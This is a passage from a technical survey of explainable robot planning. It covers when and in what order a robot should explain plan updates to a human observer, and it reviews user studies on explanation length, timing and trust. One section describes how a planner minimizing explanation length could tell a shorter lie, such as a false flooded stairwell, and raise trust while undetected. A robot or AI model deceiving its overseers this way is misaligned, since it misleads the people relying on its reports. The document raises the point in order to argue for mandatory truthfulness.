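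The rule doesn't solve the problem with route A, though, because the late schedule obeys it by giving each update before the step it concerns. It also doesn't cover actions the robot never takes. An observer who knows that B's door is unlocked will expect the robot to take B, so they need to hear that B's floor is gone, ideally before the robot leaves the entrance.

### Splitting an explanation across the plan

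Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues (2019), in *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming*, base the timing on what the observer expects. They split an explanation into pieces, each a set of updates that the robot gives before a particular action:

1. Compute the plan that the observer expects.
2. Find the first action where the robot's plan differs from it. The next piece has to come before this action.
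3. Find updates that make the expected plan agree with the robot's plan up to and including this action.
4. Add these updates to the observer's model and repeat until no differences remain.

The three variants differ in what has to agree:

| Variant | What has to match the robot's plan | Assumption about the observer |
|---|---|---|
| Plan prefix (OEG-PP) | All actions so far and the next one | They reconsider earlier actions and have only one best plan in mind. |
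| Next action (OEG-NA) | Only the next action | They don't look back. |
| Any prefix (OEG-AP) | All actions so far and the next one, in at least one of the observer's optimal plans | They accept any plan that is as good as the best. |

In the plan-prefix variant, a later piece of the explanation must not make an earlier action look wrong. The exact method ensures this by searching backward from the robot's model for the largest set of updates that can safely be postponed. The opening of the plan must still match what the observer expects, whichever of those updates the observer has received. This search is slow, so the researchers used a forward search that looks for the smallest next piece and backtracks if it spoils an earlier match. Because the search may backtrack, the robot has to compute all the pieces before it starts acting, even though it gives them during execution.

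The any-prefix variant solves two planning problems in the observer's model instead of listing all of the observer's optimal plans. One problem has no restrictions, and the other requires the plan to begin with the robot's actions so far. If both solutions have the same cost, those actions begin an optimal plan and need no explanation. To enforce the required opening, the paper has each of these actions add a marker that the next one needs. As described, this isn't enough, because a plan that uses none of these actions would also pass. Making every other action require the last marker would fix this.

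The published method covers only differences in how the two models describe actions, but the same idea applies to route A. Routes A and C share no steps, so the robot's plan differs from the expected one at the first step. The observer won't expect that step until they know both points are clear, so the robot has to give both updates at the entrance. The exact backward search would add the update about B's floor, which gives the minimally monotonic explanation.

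Splitting the explanation therefore helps only when the observer's mistakes affect different parts of the plan. If the robot also had to photograph the far room, and the observer didn't know that it must calibrate its camera first, the robot could wait to explain this until it reached the room.

In simulations on ten Rover and Barman problems, each piece of a split explanation contained 1.0 to 1.7 updates on average, while a single explanation at the start contained three to six. In total, the plan-prefix variant needed as many updates as the single explanation or one more, and the next-action variant needed up to four more.

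The any-prefix variant needed fewer updates than the supposedly minimal explanation in all ten problems. This shouldn't be possible, because once the last piece of its explanation makes the robot's plan optimal for the observer, the pieces together form a complete explanation, which can't be shorter than the minimal one. The minimal-explanation baseline probably required the planner to return exactly the robot's plan, which is stricter than requiring the plan to be optimal.

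### Online explanations tested with people

Zakershahrak and colleagues tested the method with people who supervised a simulated Mars rover. The introduction given to participants did not mention that the rover had limited storage and memory, or that it had to calibrate its camera for each target. Participants watched a plan of 30 actions and marked each action as questionable or not. Two of the 30 were random actions the researchers had inserted. To make the job more demanding, the researchers also gave participants three spatial puzzles to solve.

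The researchers recruited 150 people, 30 for each type of explanation, and kept 94 responses. One comparison group received the whole explanation at the start, and another received the same content in random pieces spread evenly over the plan.

| Explanation | People | Updates | Accuracy | Actions questioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole, at the start | 19 | 5 | 80.4% | 7.3 |
| Random pieces | 19 | 5 | 74.6% | 8.8 |
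| Plan prefix | 20 | 6 | 85.8% | 5.3 |
| Next action | 18 | 5 | 85.2% | 5.3 |
| Any prefix | 18 | 3 | 87.2% | 4.9 |

The online groups were more accurate and questioned fewer actions than the other two (p < 0.001 for both). They also reported lower workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire. The three online variants did not differ significantly from each other.

The group that received random pieces did worse than the one that received everything at the start, so splitting an explanation helps only if the pieces come when they are relevant. The number of updates can't explain the results, since the plan-prefix group received the most and still did well.

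The researchers take the lower number of questioned actions as a sign of trust, but for a supervisor it matters which actions people stopped questioning. If accuracy is the share of all 30 actions that a person judged correctly, the table implies that people who received the whole explanation at the start wrongly questioned about 5.6 sound actions on average and missed about 0.3 of the two bad ones. The online groups wrongly questioned 3.4 to 3.9 and missed 0.45 to 0.55. The gain came from fewer false alarms, and the online groups may have detected slightly fewer real errors. These estimates are rough, partly because the paper reports excluding people who failed to identify the two inserted actions.

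### Choosing the order of the updates

Even when the robot gives all its updates at once, it has to order them. Suppose that, in the four-route example, it decides to tell the observer everything about B. If it mentions the unlocked door first, the observer switches from expecting C to expecting B, then back to C on hearing about the floor. If it mentions the floor first, the observer expects C throughout.

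*Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming* (Zhang and Zakershahrak, 2019) proposed ordering the updates so that the expected plan changes as little as possible along the way. In the paper's example of poor ordering, Amy wants to go to an outlet mall. Her friend Monica should start by telling her that the shops are closed for a holiday, but mentions this only after saying that the car is ready and that the rain will soon stop.

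They measure each change by the difference in cost between successive expected plans, or by the number of edits that turn one plan into the next. For B, the cost measure gives 9 + 9 = 18 if the door comes first and 0 if the floor does. They also offer versions that square each change, which favor several small changes over one large one. The search estimate for these versions is half the square of the remaining difference, and they wrongly claim that it never overestimates. If the remaining difference is 4, the estimate is 8, but four changes of 1 have a squared total of only 4, so the search may miss the best order.

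In *Order Matters*, Zakershahrak, Marpally and colleagues (2020) learned the order from people instead. They treated an explanation as a series of steps between observer models and scored each step with a weighted sum of features. Some features measure how much the expected plan changes, while others depend on the task, such as where a hazard lies. They set the weights with inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the weights under which people's chosen orders are most likely. A search then finds the order with the best score. The paper defines this score as a quantity to minimize, but its search formula maximizes it, so an implementer should check the sign.

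In the first experiment, participants had to guide a trapped person out of an office building after an earthquake by explaining what had changed, one fact at a time. The researchers trained the method on 66 responses and tested it on 27 from three new scenarios, of which it matched 23. The paper doesn't report how often a simpler rule would have matched, so it is hard to judge how much the method learned.

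The second experiment was set in a damaged nuclear plant with seven locations that might be dangerous. The researchers learned the weights from 21 people. The two measures of how much the plan's actions changed received weights of 0.44 and 0.46, while the change in plan cost received only 0.04. This suggests people care more about whether the plan changes than about its cost, although the researchers note that costs in this task were very simple.

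New participants then received the warnings in one of three orders and had to find the right route.

| Order | Correct routes | Workload score |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 26 of 27 (96%) | 41.9 |
| Random | 41 of 48 (85%) | 52.5 |
| By distance from the start | 8 of 12 (67%) | 58.4 |

Zakershahrak and colleagues report a significant difference in workload. The evidence on accuracy is weaker because the groups were small and uneven. The learned order led to one wrong route and the random order to seven, and an exact test on these counts gives p ≈ 0.25. But the learned order requires nothing extra of the observer, so even a modest benefit would justify it.

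### Recent evidence on timing

Most newer studies concern robot failures or refusals, not sound plans that look wrong, so they bear on the choice only indirectly.

Some evidence supports explaining in advance. LeMasurier (2024) compared a robot that predicted problems and explained them beforehand with one that explained them after they occurred. People trusted the first robot more and found its explanations more timely and easier to understand. However, *Explaining Before or After Acting?* (2021), a pre-registered study of undesirable behavior by a social robot, found that explaining first did not have the expected effect. A warning may help people deal with a problem without making them like the behavior more.

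An explanation at the moment of surprise may come too late to prevent the first reaction. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot teammate that at one point refused to help for 30 seconds. It told half only that it was busy, and told the others that it first had to help someone evacuate. On a ten-point scale, trust fell from 8.1 to 4.3 without the explanation and from 8.0 to 4.7 with it. By the end of the game, trust had recovered to 6.2 without the explanation and 7.9 with it. A warning before the refusal might have prevented some of the drop, but the study didn't test one.

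Delaying an explanation can work when the observer is busy and doesn't need to act. Hamid, Li and Liang (2026), in *When2Talk*, put 41 people in a simulated self-driving car. One version of the car spoke at every event. The other spoke at once, waited 20 seconds or stayed silent, depending on the event and what the passenger was doing. In the two situations with a delay, ratings of interruption fell from 4.0 and 4.3 to 2.6 and 2.5 on a seven-point scale, and the researchers detected no loss of usefulness. Silence also reduced interruption, but it lowered ratings of usefulness, for example from 4.7 to 2.4 when a pedestrian crossed the road.

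Average trust was almost the same for both versions, but people who already trusted self-driving cars viewed the selective one more favorably. Some of the others wanted a message as proof that the car had detected the event. These passengers had no way to stop the car, so their position differs from a rescue commander's.

Speaking up can sometimes lower trust. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), people trusted a robot less when it didn't acknowledge obvious errors, but also when it announced a brief freeze that most people hadn't noticed. A robot that explains every small detour may draw attention to things the observer would have ignored. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) found that people wanted explanations more when an action surprised them. This fits the online method, which explains only where the robot's plan departs from the expected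 one.

Asking people when they want explanations may not produce a consistent answer. In *When to Explain*, Love, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) had a robot fetch objects for eight older adults at home and explain itself before, during or after the task. The participants mostly wanted short, infrequent explanations, with more detail after a failure. In later discussions, one group of three preferred longer explanations because the talking felt like company, while another group of three wanted none. Some had changed their minds since the home visits. Eight people provide only weak evidence, but the results suggest making the timing adjustable.

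If the robot explains at the last moment, it has to leave the observer time to react. *Timing Matters*, by Bairy, Hajnorouzi and colleagues, describes a game in which 17 people took an average of 2.6 seconds to act on a brief color cue. A fact about a building takes longer to understand, so the robot should allow considerably more time.

### Computing early and explaining later

The robot can compute an explanation long before giving it. If it starts the search only when the observer asks, the observer has to wait, possibly for minutes even in a small problem. A planner that chooses the plan and the explanation together finds the explanation before it shows the plan, so the robot can answer immediately. However, the robot starts later, even if nobody asks for an explanation.

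If the plan is fixed, the robot can start moving immediately and compute the explanation on the way. This works well when the route is already approved and the observer rarely asks for explanations.

A stored explanation can also go out of date. Unless it is monotonic, it may no longer be enough once the observer has heard about B's door. It can also be longer than necessary, since an observer who has watched the robot pass the first point on A only needs to hear about the second. Before answering, the robot should therefore update its estimate of the observer's model and check the stored explanation against it.

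Explaining only when asked can change which plan is best. Suppose each update in an explanation adds 4 to the total and the observer asks for an explanation with probability *p*. The expected totals are 5 + 8*p* for A, 7 + 4*p* for D and 12 for C. D is best at 11 if the observer always asks, but A is best if they ask less than half the time. This calculation assumes that an observer who doesn't ask isn't confused, so a designer should add a penalty for unexplained behavior before relying on it.

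## Testing whether the trade-off suits the observer

The trade-off weight determines how heavily each update counts in the optimization, but planning includes no check with the observer on whether that weight suits them. Most of the evidence on how people respond to balanced plans comes from one experiment, published in 2019.

### The 2019 search-and-rescue study

Chakraborti and colleagues asked 27 people to play the external commander in a mock rescue. Each person saw 12 maps and knew that the robot's map might differ. The robot proposed a route on each map, and the participant judged whether it was optimal or merely workable. Participants who were unsure could skip the map or ask for an explanation, which appeared as changes to their map.

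Participants earned 50 points for a correct judgment, and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for each explanation they requested. Skipping carried no penalty. The researchers also warned them that they would lose 400 points for accepting an impossible plan, although the study contained none. Everyone received $10, plus a bonus of up to $10 for a high score.

On six maps, the robot proposed its own optimal plan. On the others, it could instead propose an explicable plan with no explanation or a balanced plan with a short one. The paper reports 382 responses, but 27 people judging 12 maps each would give only 324, and the authors don't explain the difference.

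They expected people to ask about balanced plans as often as about optimal ones, because both look suboptimal on the commander's map. They compared request rates on the two maps that had both a balanced and an explicable version.

| Plan | Average updates | Average plan cost | Responses compared | Asked for an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 2.5 | 5.5 | 29 | about 75–80% |
| Balanced | 1 | 8.5 | 12 | about 75–80% |
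| Explicable | 0 | 16 | 13 | almost a third |

The averages for updates and cost come from a larger set of maps. They show that the planner accepts a higher plan cost in exchange for a shorter explanation, as intended, but they don't measure how people respond to the plans.

People seem to have asked about explicable plans less often. If they asked about 4 of the 13 explicable plans and 32 of the 41 others, which fits the reported percentages, an exact test gives p ≈ 0.005. The evidence is somewhat weaker than this p-value suggests, because each participant supplied two of the 54 responses.

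The similarity between balanced and optimal plans is much less certain. Suppose people asked about 9 of the 12 balanced plans and 23 of the 29 optimal ones. The rates would be 75% and 79%, but with only 12 responses for balanced plans, a 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from 33 percentage points lower for balanced plans to 24 points higher.

A bigger sample would still not show whether balanced plans help the observer. A balanced plan's advantage is its shorter explanation, but participants decided whether to ask before seeing the explanation, and the game deducted 5 points for a request regardless of the explanation's length. The participants also had no other duties, whereas the main argument for short explanations is that a commander is busy. It is unclear how the game scored balanced plans, which look optimal after the explanation even though the robot knows a better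 route.

There is stronger evidence that explanations work at all. In a companion paper about the same 27 people, Chakraborti and colleagues report that most participants who received a complete explanation of the robot's optimal plan correctly judged that the plan was optimal. Most also found the explanations helpful and easy to understand.

Later papers rely on this study. *Expectation-Aware Planning*, by Sreedharan and colleagues, cites it as having validated balanced plans. The 2024 journal article *Planning with mental models*, also by Sreedharan and colleagues, mentions human studies in its abstract, but it reuses the 2019 abstract's sentence and announces no new experiment. A builder should probably count the 2019 and 2024 reports as one study.

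### When the robot misjudges what the observer believes

Chakraborti and colleagues accept that the robot's estimate of the observer's model may be wrong, but reply that a robot can only plan and explain with the information it has.

Suppose the robot chooses D and tells the commander that the one point on it is clear. If the commander already knew this, the robot has wasted a message. A builder can detect this mistake in advance by asking the commander which route they expect, since a commander who knows the point is clear will name D instead of C.

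But if the commander thinks D is blocked at two points, they still expect C, as the robot predicted, so asking what they expect doesn't reveal the robot's error about their beliefs. The error shows only when the commander objects after the explanation. A test should therefore also ask people to mark what they believe is blocked.

*Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) describes a study with a similar check. The researchers led participants to expect light traffic and asked about this belief before showing them a taxi's schedule. They report that participants came to believe traffic was heavy after seeing the schedule, so an estimate of what people believe can be right at the start and become wrong as they watch.

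If the robot knows which beliefs it is unsure about, it can give an explanation that works in every case. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* calls this a conformant explanation. For example, the robot may not know whether the commander has heard that B's door is unlocked. It can add the update that B's floor is gone, which rules out B either way. C then needs one update, D two and A three. If each update adds 4 to the total, the totals are 16, 15 and 17, so D is still the best choice, but the uncertainty has added one update to the explanation for every option.

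Besch and colleagues avoid needing a full estimate. Their assistive robot waits until the user asks why it can't do something, and a language model then infers the user's beliefs from the question. It checks in turn whether the robot knows the object, whether the action is in fact possible, whether the robot can currently see the object, and whether a precondition of the action is unmet.

They tested the system on 40 recorded situations, three times each. It correctly explained every case in which the robot failed to find an object and 79% of cases with an unmet precondition. Many of the errors came from obscure names in the robot's model, such as a kitchen cabinet listed under its product name, which the language model sometimes mistook for a bag. Adding a small dictionary raised the 79% to 92%. They have not yet tested the system in a user study.

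This method can't replace the estimate in a balanced planner, because the planner has to know how long each explanation would be before it chooses a route, and the user hasn't asked any questions by then. The system also doesn't explain why a plan is optimal. But each question reveals something about the user's beliefs, so a robot could use the questions to improve its estimate for the next task.

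### When the observer has the facts but not the answer

The 2019 results suggest that people often can't find the best plan in their own model, or don't trust their answer. Almost a third of the time, participants asked about plans that were optimal on their map. They also failed to ask about 20–25% of the plans that looked suboptimal. In the companion paper, the second figure is around 40%, possibly because that paper covers more maps.

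The researchers attribute the missing requests mainly to limited reasoning. The unnecessary ones probably also arose because the game rewarded caution, which the researchers mention too. If an explanation always resolves the doubt, asking is worthwhile for anyone less than about 93% sure of the answer. Because of the 400-point penalty, even someone otherwise certain should ask if they think there is just over a 1% chance that the plan is impossible. A participant who asked once on every map and judged every plan correctly would score 540, exactly enough for the top bonus.

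These participants knew that their map might be wrong, so they had reason to want confirmation. The robot couldn't provide it, because its explanations contained only model updates, and confirming a correct belief isn't a model update. Participants who asked about an explicable plan therefore lost 5 points and received an empty explanation.

The objective therefore underestimates the total cost of explicable plans. Suppose a third of observers ask about C, and confirming that their map is right takes as much effort as one update. If each update adds *p* to the total cost, C costs 12 + *p*/3 on average and D costs 7 + *p*. C is then better only when *p* is above 7.5, compared with 5 if the observers' questions are ignored.

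More facts about the map won't help an observer who already has the right map but can't compare the routes on it. In an experiment by Chakraborti and colleagues, people who explained plans to a teammate considered map changes necessary but were less sure that those changes were enough. Some also wrote a comparison of the costs. A robot could likewise say that D takes 7 minutes and C takes 12.

Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2025) propose a more general solution in *Explain It as Simple as Possible, but No Simpler*. Their system applies a series of simplifications to the robot's model and uses the simpler version to explain the decision. In the collapsed building, the simpler model might be a map that shows the four routes and their total costs but leaves out the individual rooms. They developed the method for problems with uncertain outcomes and tested it in simulations and with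 users.

Simplification makes a plan easier to check without changing the number of updates, so the original objective does not reward it. Chakraborti and colleagues conclude that future versions should include how hard it is for the person to analyze plans and explanations.

### Length as a measure of burden

People seem to prefer shorter explanations, at least when the difference is large. *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025) reports a study in which participants compared explanations of a meeting schedule. One group chose between an explanation that cited two preferences and one that cited three. For another group, the longer explanation cited four. Participants favored the shorter explanation, much more strongly in the second group.

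*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) reports less consistent results. A contrastive explanation gives only the reasons the system did one thing instead of another. Winikoff compared such explanations with longer, full ones and with no explanation, using a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. The analysis covered 104 people and six scenarios.

People preferred the shorter explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others. Ratings of quality and level of detail did not differ significantly in any scenario. But people given the shorter explanations trusted both systems more, with median scores of 3.5 and 3.67 out of 5, compared with 3.0 and 3.17 for full explanations. In two scenarios, people given a full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people given none.

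Winikoff suspects that in one of the scenarios where people preferred the full explanation, the short one addressed the wrong alternative. It explained why the robot had not tossed the pancake, so it left out that the pancake was ready to flip. A robot that misjudges which route the observer has in mind could make the same mistake.

An explanation can also reduce the observer's effort. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), a study of computer-assisted optimization tasks, explanations lowered reported mental demand and effort, and the three formats tested did not differ significantly. The objective includes explanation only as a penalty, so once a plan looks optimal to the observer, any further update worsens the objective, even if it would make the plan easier to check.

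People who explain plans don't always aim for brevity. In the teammate experiment, participants mostly listed every difference between the maps unless the researchers asked for as little information as possible. This suggests that the first few updates may add very little burden, but it doesn't show that long explanations are harmless, because the maps had few differences and nobody was short of time.

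Two explanations of the same length can also take different amounts of effort to understand. In a test, the sign of this is that people take longer over one or make more mistakes with it.

### Why the updates have to be true

The weighted sum has no term for whether an explanation is true, and a false explanation could be shorter than a true one. The designer therefore has to require every update to be true.

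Suppose the observer believes route A is open but expects the robot to take one of three shorter routes, each of which is blocked at a different point. The robot needs three true updates to justify A. If all three shorter routes start in the same stairwell, it could instead falsely claim that the stairwell is flooded. A planner that minimized explanation length would choose this single false update over the three true ones.

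User tests wouldn't reliably reveal that a robot was lying, because a robot that lied could get better results than an honest one for reading time, workload and even trust, as long as nobody found out. Truthfulness therefore has to be a fixed rule that no value of α can override. Sreedharan and colleagues write in their book that the same mental models can be used for obfuscation and deception.

The rule covers what the robot says but not what it leaves out. Researchers can measure how much these omissions matter by showing participants the full map afterwards and asking whether the explanation was fair.

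### A test protocol

A builder can separate these problems by testing them in order:

1. Give participants the outdated floor plan. Before showing the robot's plan, ask which route they expect and which points they think are blocked. This tests the robot's estimate of their beliefs.
2. Give a separate group the correct map and ask for the best route. Their mistakes can't come from missing facts, so they show how well people reason about the task.
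3. Show the robot's plan and explanation. Use maps on which routes of equal cost need one, two or four updates, so that length varies while plan cost stays the same. Include different kinds of update at each length.
4. Give participants a side task, such as answering radio messages, so that attention has a cost. Include some plans that really are bad, to see whether explanations make people accept too much.
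5. Afterwards, ask participants to mark the blocked points again, then show them the full map.

The main measures are whether participants judge the plan correctly, how long they take and how much of the side task they miss. Participants can also rate their own workload with the NASA Task Load Index. The marked maps can be scored by counting the edits that separate a person's final model from the truth, as proposed in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025). A balanced explanation leaves some errors uncorrected on purpose, so the builder should also compare the person's final model with the one the robot predicted.

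Ratings can't replace these measures. *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (2026) reports navigation experiments in which people consistently rated better explanations as more helpful, but how much their paths improved varied by map.

Total time can also mislead. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) concluded that explanations added no cognitive load after participants took 3.55 minutes per scenario with them and 3.68 without. But individual times varied by around three minutes, and the totals included watching a video and writing an answer. A few extra seconds of effort could easily go unnoticed, so a builder should time the explanation and the judgment separately.

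The test also needs far more responses than the 12 that the 2019 study had for balanced plans. It takes about 140 independent responses per plan type to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in requests from 80% to 65%.

To turn the results into a weight, the builder has to express the burden of an update in units of plan cost. If route costs are in minutes and a minute of the commander's attention matters as much as a minute of delay, the robot should take route A when each update takes 1.5 minutes of attention, D when it takes 3, and C when it takes 6.

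| Result | What to change |
|---|---|
| People expect other routes or mark other obstacles than the robot predicted | The observer's model, not α |
| People choose a worse route even with the correct map | Add cost comparisons or a simplified map |
| Each update takes more effort than α assumes | Lower α |
| Each update takes less effort than α assumes | Raise α |
| Effort rises sharply after a certain number of updates | Cap the length of explanations |
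| Explanations of equal length take unequal effort | Give each kind of update its own weight |
| People often want confirmation of explicable plans | Add the expected cost of confirming them |

The builder should also check how individuals differ. In the 2019 study, participants seemed to fall into two groups, one much more inclined to ask for explanations than the other, though with 27 people this may be chance. If a larger test finds the same pattern in the effort people spend on each update, an average α could suit neither group, and the robot should use a different α for each.
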